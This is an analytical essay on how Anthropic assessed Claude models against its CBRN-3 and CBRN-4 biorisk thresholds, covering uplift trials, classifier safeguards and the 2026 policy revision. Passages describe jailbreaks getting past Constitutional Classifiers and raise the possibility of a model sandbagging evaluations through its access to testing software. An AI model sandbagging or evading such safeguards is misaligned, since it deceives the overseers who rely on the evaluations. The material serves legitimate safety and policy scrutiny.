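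All participants, with or without a model, made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic's later article for sceptics, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), adds that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group.

### Red teamers and automated tests

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They reported whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk, and had no pass mark to apply. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. The model still made critical errors, which Anthropic said would have prevented real-world success "for many actors". Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

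The automated tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step virology, first task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3 capability; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Multi-step virology, second task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 | Beat experts on 17 | Beat experts on 17 |
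| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four | Reached it on three | Close to it on three |
| Design task that includes evading the screening of DNA orders | Succeeds fully for at least one pathogen | Did not succeed | Did not succeed |

Opus 4 passed the upper mark on the first virology task, which indicates ASL-3 capability under the test's rule. Anthropic wrote only that the result increased its concern. It had some reason not to conclude more, since the score allowed five attempts and Anthropic wants consistent, reliable performance before it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Opus 4 did no better than earlier models on the questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people had to grade the answers.

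No single result was decisive, and Anthropic did not publish a formula for combining the results. It put most of its effort into "rule-out" tests, on which a poor score shows that a model lacks an ability. A good score doesn't show that the model has the ability, so when a model scores too well to be ruled out, as Opus 4 did, these tests can't establish whether it has the ability.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

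Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was still far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. Its uplift of 1.70 times was only a little above the regraded figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Deloitte specialists found those two models similar and Opus 4 clearly stronger.

The case for keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was weaker than the case for putting Opus 4 under ASL-3, because Anthropic had to show that Sonnet 4 was safe enough. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule calls for further evaluation. The trial was the obvious further evaluation, but Anthropic acknowledged that participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released one. Anthropic planned more tests and did not expect them to change the decision. The specialists' comparison is probably the best support for the decision, although it shows mainly that Sonnet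 4 resembled a model Anthropic had already accepted. In February, Anthropic had considered that model close enough to the threshold to warn that its successor might need ASL-3.

### How Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model was far enough below CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic concluded from three kinds of evidence that the model was "still far from" this threshold.

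**Creative biology.** SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a weak proxy for the ability to invent new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.37 for Sonnet 4 and 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 reached 0.81 when only the best of its 30 answers to each question counted, but Anthropic thought the average was more realistic because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. The test had no pass mark. Anthropic counted a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

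**Computational biology.** Faculty.ai helped build six tasks on analysing and designing pathogens with specialist software. On four of them, every model scored clearly below the threshold for ruling out the capability. Of the other two, half the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded the threshold on one, and a substantial number exceeded it on the other. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the models had found answers in the literature or remembered them from training instead of doing the original work the test was meant to measure.

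**Expert red teaming.** One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing versions of Opus 4 without safeguards. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and unlikely to help experts enough to cause substantial concern.

These results make it unlikely that Opus 4 could turn a group of junior biologists into a world-class weapons team, which was the policy's working definition of CBRN-4, but they don't show how far the model was from that threshold. Two of the three findings are that Opus 4 was no better than its predecessor, and such comparisons can miss small gains that eventually carry models past a threshold. Anthropic saw this problem in the creative biology test and did not treat the test as strong evidence. SecureBio's researchers also expected human experts to score only about 10 per cent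 on their questions, so every model had already scored far above the only human figure available.

All three tests concerned biology. For the other weapons that CBRN-4 covers, Anthropic again relied on government bodies and published none of their findings. It also described its work on the ASL-4 threat models as preliminary.

### How Anthropic read CBRN-3 in practice

Anthropic had to decide what kind of help its safeguards should prevent, and in several respects it chose a narrower range than the wording of CBRN-3 covers.

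CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sets no minimum number of victims, but Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report on the new protections, the main filters initially covered biological weapons "exclusively". Kaplan told TIME that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse.

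This is partly defensible under the policy. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard concerns misuse of "the capability in question", so if Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 were only about biological weapons, filters for biology might be enough. But Anthropic never published a finding that the model was below CBRN-3 for chemical weapons, and nothing in the policy's text supports the limit to pandemics.

According to the announcement, the safeguards were also meant to stop help with "extended, end-to-end" work, but not to keep users from extracting single, commonly available facts. This fits the "and" in the policy's main table better than the "or" in Appendix C, though Anthropic used both wordings in May 2025.

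Anthropic went furthest beyond the policy's text in its account of meaningful help. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumed that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of questions over weeks or months. The report provisionally left threats that didn't involve such long contact out of its main analysis. The policy gives an attacker up to a year, but does not specify how many questions they must ask or over how long.

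If a novice got a good plan from the model in two days and spent the next six months carrying it out alone, that could well count as significant help under the policy. Anthropic recognised this possibility and wasn't confident about how likely it was, but thought that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. Its own trial, however, measured short-term help, since participants had at most two days to write a plan. The evidence that brought Opus 4 under ASL-3 therefore came from a type of use that Anthropic treated as secondary in its safeguards analysis. The gap is smaller in practice, because the filters are meant to block harmful answers in short conversations as well.

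The policy had left open whether the baseline included chatbots from 2023. In the announcement, however, Anthropic described the help it wanted to prevent as going beyond what is possible "without large language models", so the baseline evidently excluded those chatbots.

Finally, Anthropic interpreted the policy's requirement that safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. It took this to mean finding the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It argued that nobody could reliably quantify the risk, and that the burden of covering every unlikely route would outweigh the benefit. It also admitted that a reader could reasonably understand the standard as requiring broader coverage or greater assurance. The policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer settle unintended ambiguities, so Anthropic could choose an interpretation.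 But its interpretations concerning weapons and the length of help narrowed what the safeguards had to achieve, and the company made them in supporting reports rather than by amending the policy.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the other safeguards

The main new protection was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that check both what a user asks and what Claude answers, in real time, and can stop an answer. Anthropic built them in three stages:

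1. It wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into forbidden ones, clearly acceptable ones, and ones that may be acceptable but are relevant to the threat.
2. It had a model generate artificial examples of questions and answers in each category.
3. It trained the classifiers on these examples to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through.

The filters work separately from Claude's training to refuse, so an attacker has to get past both. Anthropic had tested earlier versions of the filters in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and their jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than a model without safeguards would give.

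This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that the filters on Opus 4 do, because they covered a different subject and used smaller models, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer innocent questions. In automated tests of the release version, the filters stopped 99.7 per cent of harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, but that figure doesn't show how well they would work against new ones.

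Anthropic also ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help people plan how to acquire an infectious virus. It divided 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight. One group had internet search, another had internet search and a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as weak.

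Several slower measures supported the filters. More powerful classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards, outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Approved organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak, it could have a model write many variations on it and train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes, though testing and release took longer. In an experiment on old red-teaming data, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 per cent, but it also made the filters more likely to block harmless biology questions.

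Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to still be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. At that rate, an attacker working for 180 days would have 18 to 36 days of access. That is far less than continuous help but could be enough for dozens of questions. Anthropic's confidence therefore depended partly on jailbreaks making the model less useful, and it acknowledged that this needed more research.

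Anthropic relied on more than 100 security controls, including a rule that company computers may run only approved software. About 5.2 per cent of staff worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy anticipates. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard these controls had to meet, so that it no longer required protection against many insiders.

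### Could a written plan show real danger?

Three weeks after the release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined the evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They objected that outsiders could not tell what the acquisition trial measured, because Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind its limits. They also noticed that Opus 4 could reach the 5-times limit only if plans could score above 100 per cent, the same problem as in the February trial. Some secrecy is justified, but they doubted that revealing the range of possible scores would help anyone build a weapon.

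Another objection is that planning an attack is much easier than carrying it out. Laboratory work depends partly on physical skills learned only by practice, and it requires equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. A written test captures little of either. Ho and Berg thought these objections had some merit but did not rule out the risk. For example, virology experts don't seem to consider hands-on skill more important than every other obstacle, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

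Anthropic agreed that the trial was an imperfect proxy. In its September reply to sceptics, it described a 2024 pilot study in which eight people did basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it. Anthropic took this as a sign that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many believe. That is possible, but the procedures were fairly basic, and a model has less to add if novices can manage without one. The study was too small to conclude much from, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger one.

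Few other companies had run such a trial. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3. With 8 to 10 people per group, Anthropic's trial was still imprecise, but critics knew of its weaknesses largely because Anthropic had published the design.

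Ho and Berg concluded that tests of this kind do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3, because the tests left the danger plausible. This is consistent with the policy, which requires safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities. That concern applies less to this decision, in which Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards, than to its conclusions about Sonnet 4 and CBRN-4, which let it release a model with fewer safeguards.

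### How far below is far enough?

A decision based on "we cannot rule it out" also lets a company avoid explaining where its threshold is. Opus 4 was below the acceptable limit in the main trial, above the upper threshold on one virology task and well below the threshold on weapons knowledge. Anthropic never stated which combination of results would have put the model over CBRN-3, or how far below 2.8 times the uplift had to be for ASL-2. An uplift of 1.70 times was low enough and 2.53 times was too high, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision for a model at 2.1 times.

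Anthropic answered that such tests are difficult and take longer as models get closer to a threshold, so it made sense to put the safeguards in place first and continue testing. That is a good answer for a single release. Unnecessary safeguards would use some extra computing and block some questions from biologists, whereas leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a pandemic.

Applying ASL-3 as a precaution is less satisfactory as a permanent arrangement, and further evidence did not resolve the doubt about whether the threshold had been crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results,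 partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had once hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it conceded that its uncertainty had weakened the case for action.

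## June 2025 to February 2026: ruling out CBRN-4 in later models

After Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave each new top model ASL-3 safeguards and no longer tried to show that the model was below CBRN-3. Before each release, it had to show that the model was still far enough below CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic released the following five models between August 2025 and February 2026. It concluded that none had crossed CBRN-4, but it became much less sure of this over that period.

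| Model | Release | Safeguards | New evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | Automated tests | Well below CBRN-4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Automated tests | CBRN-4 confidently ruled out |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Automated tests | Below even CBRN-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | Automated tests, an expert trial, red teaming | CBRN-4 not crossed, but less clearly than Anthropic wanted |
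| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | Automated tests, two expert trials, a larger red-teaming panel | CBRN-4 not crossed, with substantial uncertainty |

### Three releases without new human trials

Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the model met neither condition for a full assessment, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but did not run trials with people or expert red teaming. It also relied on the testing that governments had done for Opus 4.

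On SecureBio's creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 averaged 0.48, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4. Faculty.ai's six computational biology tasks each have a lower limit, below which a model clearly can't do the task, and an upper limit, above which it succeeds. Opus 4.1 stayed below the lower limit on four of them, as Opus 4 had. These results support the claim that Opus 4.1 was much like Opus 4, but the claim that it was well below CBRN-4 still depended on the evidence from May.

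Sonnet 4.5 did not require a full assessment either, and Anthropic again used only automated tests. It still made its strongest claim of the period about CBRN-4, writing that it "could confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities across all domains" and that its models were "significantly far away" from the CBRN threshold.

The evidence for that claim was fairly thin. Anthropic relied mainly on the computational biology tasks, and counted them as ruling out ASL-4 if a model's average stayed below the lower limit. Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below it on three of the six. On two others, several of its outputs scored above the lower limit, and Anthropic pointed out instead that the averages were below the *upper* limit. That shows the model did not reliably succeed at the tasks, but not that it clearly couldn't do them. Anthropic suspected that some high scores came from answers in the literature or the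 training data, but it also saw the model "trending towards" being able to speed up work on pathogen design.

The main decision for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was whether it needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that it did not, because it performed about as well as Sonnet 4, which had ASL-2 safeguards. Since the two thresholds concern different people, a model could in principle help a state without being useful to a novice, but this is unlikely for a model no stronger than Sonnet 4.

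### Opus 4.5 and the expert virology trial

Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, six months after Opus 4, and went through a full assessment. The most important new evidence was a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which counted critical failures out of 18.

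Anthropic set two limits in advance. It would treat either of these results as an important sign of increasing capability:

- The group with the model scored more than 2 times as high as the control group on average.
- The group with the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

The group with Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures. Its score was 1.97 times the control group's, which implies that the control group averaged about 0.34. The result would have been over the first limit if the assisted group had averaged 0.68 instead of 0.67, and no trial of this kind can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

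Six months earlier, Opus 4's uplift in the CBRN-3 trial was 2.53 times, about 90 per cent of the acceptable limit of 2.8, and Anthropic considered that too close to rule out the threshold. Opus 4.5 came closer to its limit, at 98.5 per cent, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CBRN-4.

The limit of 2.8 was Anthropic's estimate of how much uplift would keep risk acceptable, whereas the limit of 2 was only a warning sign. Anthropic called the new limits "highly conservative" because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable, and a written protocol may not reliably predict success in a laboratory. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves Anthropic with no published figure for how much uplift would put a model over CBRN-4.

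The consequences of failing to rule out the threshold also differed. In May, Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready to apply as a precaution, but by November it had not defined any ASL-4 safeguards. Nothing in the system card suggests that this influenced the decision.

During the red teaming, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned Opus 4.5 for two days and found that, unlike earlier models, it could produce some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that the specialist judged credible. It also made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called these findings a "preliminary early warning sign" and planned more tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested the model during a one-week window, but the card does not include CAISI's findings.

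The automated tests were less worrying. Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 on the creative biology questions, slightly higher than its predecessors, and remained below the lower limit on three of the six computational biology tasks. In a new test of routine bioinformatics, it scored 0.732 on the questions that human experts had also answered, while the experts scored 0.623. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to speed up experts at basic biology was unlikely to cross CBRN-4, but after this result it could not use that argument with much confidence.

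### A stricter limit for Opus 4.6

By February 2026, models scored so well on the automated tests that the results were of little use for ruling out CBRN-4. Opus 4.6 was the first model to exceed the lower limit on all six computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on a broader set of computational biology problems. Anthropic wrote that the automated tests were "largely saturated", so it relied mainly on human trials and expert red teaming.

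Anthropic repeated the virology trial, but the result would now count against the model only if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, instead of 4.5. After consulting experts, Anthropic thought the new figure better reflected the obstacles people face in carrying out a complex protocol. It no longer mentioned the limit of twice the control group's score.

| Model used | Time allowed | Average score | Uplift | Critical failures |
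|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |

The new limit makes CBRN-4 easier to rule out, because a model has to help people avoid many more mistakes before the result counts as a warning. With 6.6 failures, Opus 4.6 would have passed under the old limit too, but the new one increased its margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8. A later model whose users averaged 3 failures would have triggered the old limit but not the new one.

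Simple arithmetic supports the change. If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, fewer than 1 protocol in 100 would have no failures at an average of 4.5 per protocol, while about 15 in 100 would have none at an average of 1.8. If a single failure ruins a protocol, almost every protocol would still fail at the old limit.

Real failures are not independent, though, and the best participants probably make far fewer mistakes than average. A state programme could also follow a flawed protocol, see where it fails and correct it. Three mistakes might stop a small group that has only one chance, but delay a well-equipped laboratory by only a few months. Anthropic's reason for the stricter limit therefore applies better to small groups than to the state programmes that CBRN-4 concerns.

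The results are hard to compare across models because each group had a different amount of time. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but its participants also had one day less. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also changed the Opus 4.5 results it had published in November without explaining why (the average score went from 0.668 to 0.61, and failures from 5.8 to 5.6). If the control group's score stayed the same, the uplift for Opus 4.5 would fall from 1.97 to about 1.8 times. But if Deloitte had marked the protocols again, the control group's score might have changed too.

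### Could the model make a biologist world-class?

Anthropic also ran a new trial to test whether Opus 4.6 could raise trained researchers to the level of world-class experts. It split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including former government personnel, graded the reports.

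Anthropic had decided in advance that the result would count as a warning only if the group with the model did significantly better than the control group and at least some participants succeeded fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high and produced more high-scoring reports. But the experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second condition was not met. The results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly.

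This is useful evidence that the model did not routinely turn good biologists into exceptional ones, but weaker evidence that it could not do so occasionally. If ten people used the model and each had a 10 per cent chance of full success, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that none of them fully succeeded. A state could assign many more than ten people to the problem and might need only one good plan.

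The red teaming was broader than before. Over a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and synthetic biologists, tested the model on every stage from the first idea to production and dissemination. They generally found it useful for summarising literature and generating many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently produce insights beyond the published science. It was overconfident, invented citations and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

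Anthropic estimated from these findings and its own quantitative risk modelling that the model's uplift remained below CBRN-4, though it said the model might lower some barriers of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn by doing. It did not publish the risk model in the card, so outsiders can see the experts' general opinion but not how Anthropic used it to estimate uplift. CAISI also tested Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again described the work without giving the findings.

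Scores on the automated creative biology test also rose clearly, from 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.603 for Opus 4.6 a year later. PhD biologists had averaged 14 per cent on a subset of the questions. Most of the increases from one model to the next were small, but together they raised the score by almost half. Anthropic had warned that this kind of gradual rise could be missed.

### From a state programme to individual biologists

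Anthropic tested individual biologists for a few days on written tasks, and had to make several assumptions to reach a conclusion about states.

Anthropic first had to decide what kind of improvement to look for. The creative biology trial closely follows the policy's working definition, which is raising PhD biologists to the level of a world-class state team. In the Opus 4.5 card, however, Anthropic described CBRN-4 as raising a "second-tier" state programme to the sophistication and success of a "first-tier" one. This description starts from a state, like the policy's general wording, but requires the programme to reach the top level, like the working definition. A model that greatly helped a second-tier programme without taking it to the first tier would cross CBRN-4 under the general wording but not under this description.

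Testing PhD biologists could overstate or understate how much the model would help a state. A state's specialists already know much of what a trial participant has to learn, so the model's explanations would help them less. But they also have laboratories, colleagues and years of time. Suppose a model produces 100 ideas, two of them good. Someone with 20 hours to write a report may never find those two, while a state programme could test the most promising dozen and discard the rest. The red teamers counted the model's poor judgment as an important limitation, but it would matter less to such a programme.

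A bigger gap is that neither trial directly measured how much time the model saved, although substantially accelerating a state's existing work is enough to cross CBRN-4. Both trials gave participants a fixed amount of time and marked what they produced. The red teamers considered Opus 4.6 a force multiplier for the speed of research, and Anthropic concluded that it offered "meaningful acceleration for biological research and brainstorming". Anthropic then emphasised that the model did not provide the kind of "creative leap" needed to develop novel threats, which addresses novel weapons design but not whether the acceleration was substantial.

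The threshold requires Anthropic to judge how much a model would speed up a whole programme, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of this. A model that cuts the reading for a three-year project from ten weeks to two shortens the whole project by only about 5 per cent. If it also shortens the design and troubleshooting, the reduction could be much larger.

The published tests still covered only biology. In the system cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not run its own evaluations of chemical risks for the RSP and was prioritising biological risks. It monitored chemical misuse or mitigated it in other ways, and continued to rely on partners to assess radiological and nuclear risks.

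Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the states that might misuse a model, the abilities that would matter to them, and how those abilities would translate into real-world risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. That uncertainty weakens every later step in the case for ruling out the threshold. Adding participants would make a trial more precise, but Anthropic would still not know what score a second-tier weapons programme would need to reach.

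### What laboratory studies could add

None of the published trials for CBRN-4 involved laboratory work. For CBRN-3, Ho and Berg had examined the objection that planning is much easier than laboratory work. This objection applies differently to states, because their programmes already employ people with the practical skill that novices lack. A better protocol could therefore help a state programme more than a novice.

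Anthropic remained unsure how important practical skill was. It was funding longer studies to find out and, in the meantime, using a probabilistic model to estimate what its test results meant for the real world.

The extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported did not give a clear result, and even a clear one would have been only partly useful for assessing CBRN-4. If the trial tested basic procedures, as Anthropic's small 2024 pilot did, it would show more about how much a model helps novices than about how much it helps a state's specialists.

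Newer models also come out before such studies finish. Opus 4.6, for example, followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months. If an older model clearly helps people in the laboratory, a more capable successor probably does too, but the successor might help even if the older model doesn't. Slow laboratory studies are therefore better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at ruling it out, which Anthropic needed to do before every release.

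### "Less clear than we would like"

Anthropic's language about CBRN-4 changed between September and February. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that models were "significantly far away" from the threshold. The company repeated the phrase in the biological section of the Opus 4.5 card. But in that card's section on the release decision, it wrote that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like, and warned that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

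These two statements are hard to reconcile. The wording around "significantly far away" is nearly identical in the Sonnet 4.5 card, so Anthropic may have carried it over. Anthropic replaced the phrase in the Opus 4.6 card with "short of the CBRN-4 threshold" and acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty". It also wrote that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing" and expected later models to be harder to assess.

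Anthropic said CBRN-4 was difficult to rule out mainly because models were scoring high on the tests it used to do so, and because it did not understand the threat from states well enough. Only the first reason clearly reflected a change in the models. Anthropic already considered its work on state threats preliminary in September, when it confidently ruled out CBRN-4 on automated tests alone. Its doubts grew after it ran more demanding tests, which suggests that some of its earlier confidence came from less thorough testing.

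One critic objected that the Opus 4.5 decision seemed to depend mostly on a written trial in which the model had come extremely close to the limit. Anthropic had argued in the system card that the limits were very cautious and that the trial's protocols still contained critical errors. It was also asking more virology experts for feedback on the trial and investing in better threat models, tests and safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the decision to keep the model at ASL-3 "non-trivial".

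Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic had never specified how much doubt it would accept when ruling out a threshold. A case that was "less clear than we would like" might still be good enough, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could in principle use such access to make itself look less capable. Anthropic found no sign of such goals and did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, but it expected the risk to grow as models improved and schedules remained tight.

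Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. But in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argued that Anthropic's process as a whole "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic had already conceded much of this about CBRN-4 in its system cards, and it replaced the threshold later that month.

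## February 2026: version 3.0 replaces both thresholds

Anthropic had warned in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that it might soon be unable to rule out a model reaching CBRN-4. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and one for "novel" weapons. The larger change is that a model that reaches a threshold no longer has to meet a fixed standard before Anthropic may release it.

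### The old and new wordings

| Part | CBRN-3 | Non-novel threshold | CBRN-4 | Novel threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds | The same | Moderately resourced state programmes | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Significantly help" | "Substantially uplift" | "Significantly help" |
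| Help with what | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | The same | Developing weapons | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them |
| Which weapons | All CBRN | Chemical and biological | All CBRN | Chemical and biological |
| Scale of harm | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated | Potential for damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

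The non-novel threshold is close to the sentence in the main table of version 2.2 and keeps its example of an undergraduate STEM degree. Version 3.0 drops the competing definition in Appendix C, under which help with a single stage could be enough, so a model now meets the threshold only if it helps with the whole process.

The new condition on harm excludes some cases that CBRN-3, read literally, covered, such as a crude chemical device. But Anthropic did not specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. A footnote describes catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would have been a catastrophe under version 1.0, but might not destabilise global systems. Anthropic probably didn't mean to exclude such an attack, since it later had experts test a model on chemical scenarios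 with more than 3,000 casualties.

The novel threshold covers help to more kinds of actors than CBRN-4 did, but a much narrower range of harms. A private group with expert members now counts. A model that halved the time a state needs to produce a known agent would have crossed CBRN-4 under the general wording, but it crosses the novel threshold only if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

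The thresholds therefore still don't cover small groups of trained specialists who want a known weapon. If a model greatly raised their chance of releasing a known pathogen that could kill 100,000 people, the non-novel threshold wouldn't apply because they have more than a basic background, and the harm would be too small for the novel one. As before, this gap matters only if a model helps specialists a lot and graduates very little.

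### What became of Appendix C

Anthropic removed all the conditions in Appendix C: the attackers' full access to the model, their funding, their initial lack of expertise, the one-year limit and the 2023 baseline. It also removed the footnote about a confidential list of capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) repeats both thresholds unchanged, without restoring the conditions or the footnote.

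The baseline is the most serious loss, because Anthropic could now compare a new model with whatever tools exist that year, including other companies' chatbots. So far it hasn't done this, and in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it still measured uplift against "tools available in 2023". But Anthropic can change the baseline it uses in system cards without a board vote.

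Version 3.0 has one partial substitute, a requirement that Anthropic acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic must do this in its new Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months.

### The loss of radiological and nuclear weapons

The new thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not mention this change in its announcement, but explained it in a footnote to the first Risk Report, published with the new policy. Anthropic argued that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on radiological and nuclear weapons, for which access to materials is a bigger obstacle. It described the narrower focus as "for the time being" and was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

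The argument is convincing when applied to novices, who cannot get enriched uranium however good their instructions are. It is weaker when applied to state programmes, which may already have the material, or the means to make it, but lack the engineering knowledge. CBRN-4 was partly about this situation.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to conclude that a model is below the CBRN-4 threshold for nuclear weapons before releasing it, as version 2.2 required. The change ended little actual testing, because Anthropic had always left testing models for nuclear weapons risks to government partners.

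### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have the ASL-3 safeguards, or equally good interim measures, before releasing a model that might have crossed CBRN-3. For each threshold, version 3.0 sets out Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

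| Threshold | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | ASL-3 standards before release | Protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, by using the model or stealing it |
| Higher | ASL-4 standards expected, but never written | Protections as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, covering the likeliest routes to harm; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | The same kind of argument for more capable attackers, including well-resourced ones |

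The plan for the non-novel threshold is concrete because the safeguards already exist. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on who may use the model without these classifiers, continued searches for jailbreaks, and security controls. It may change these measures as long as they stay equally robust. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

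The recommendation for this threshold includes weaker protection against theft than ASL-3 does. It mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is roughly what ASL-2 security provides. Holden Karnofsky had argued along these lines in November 2025.

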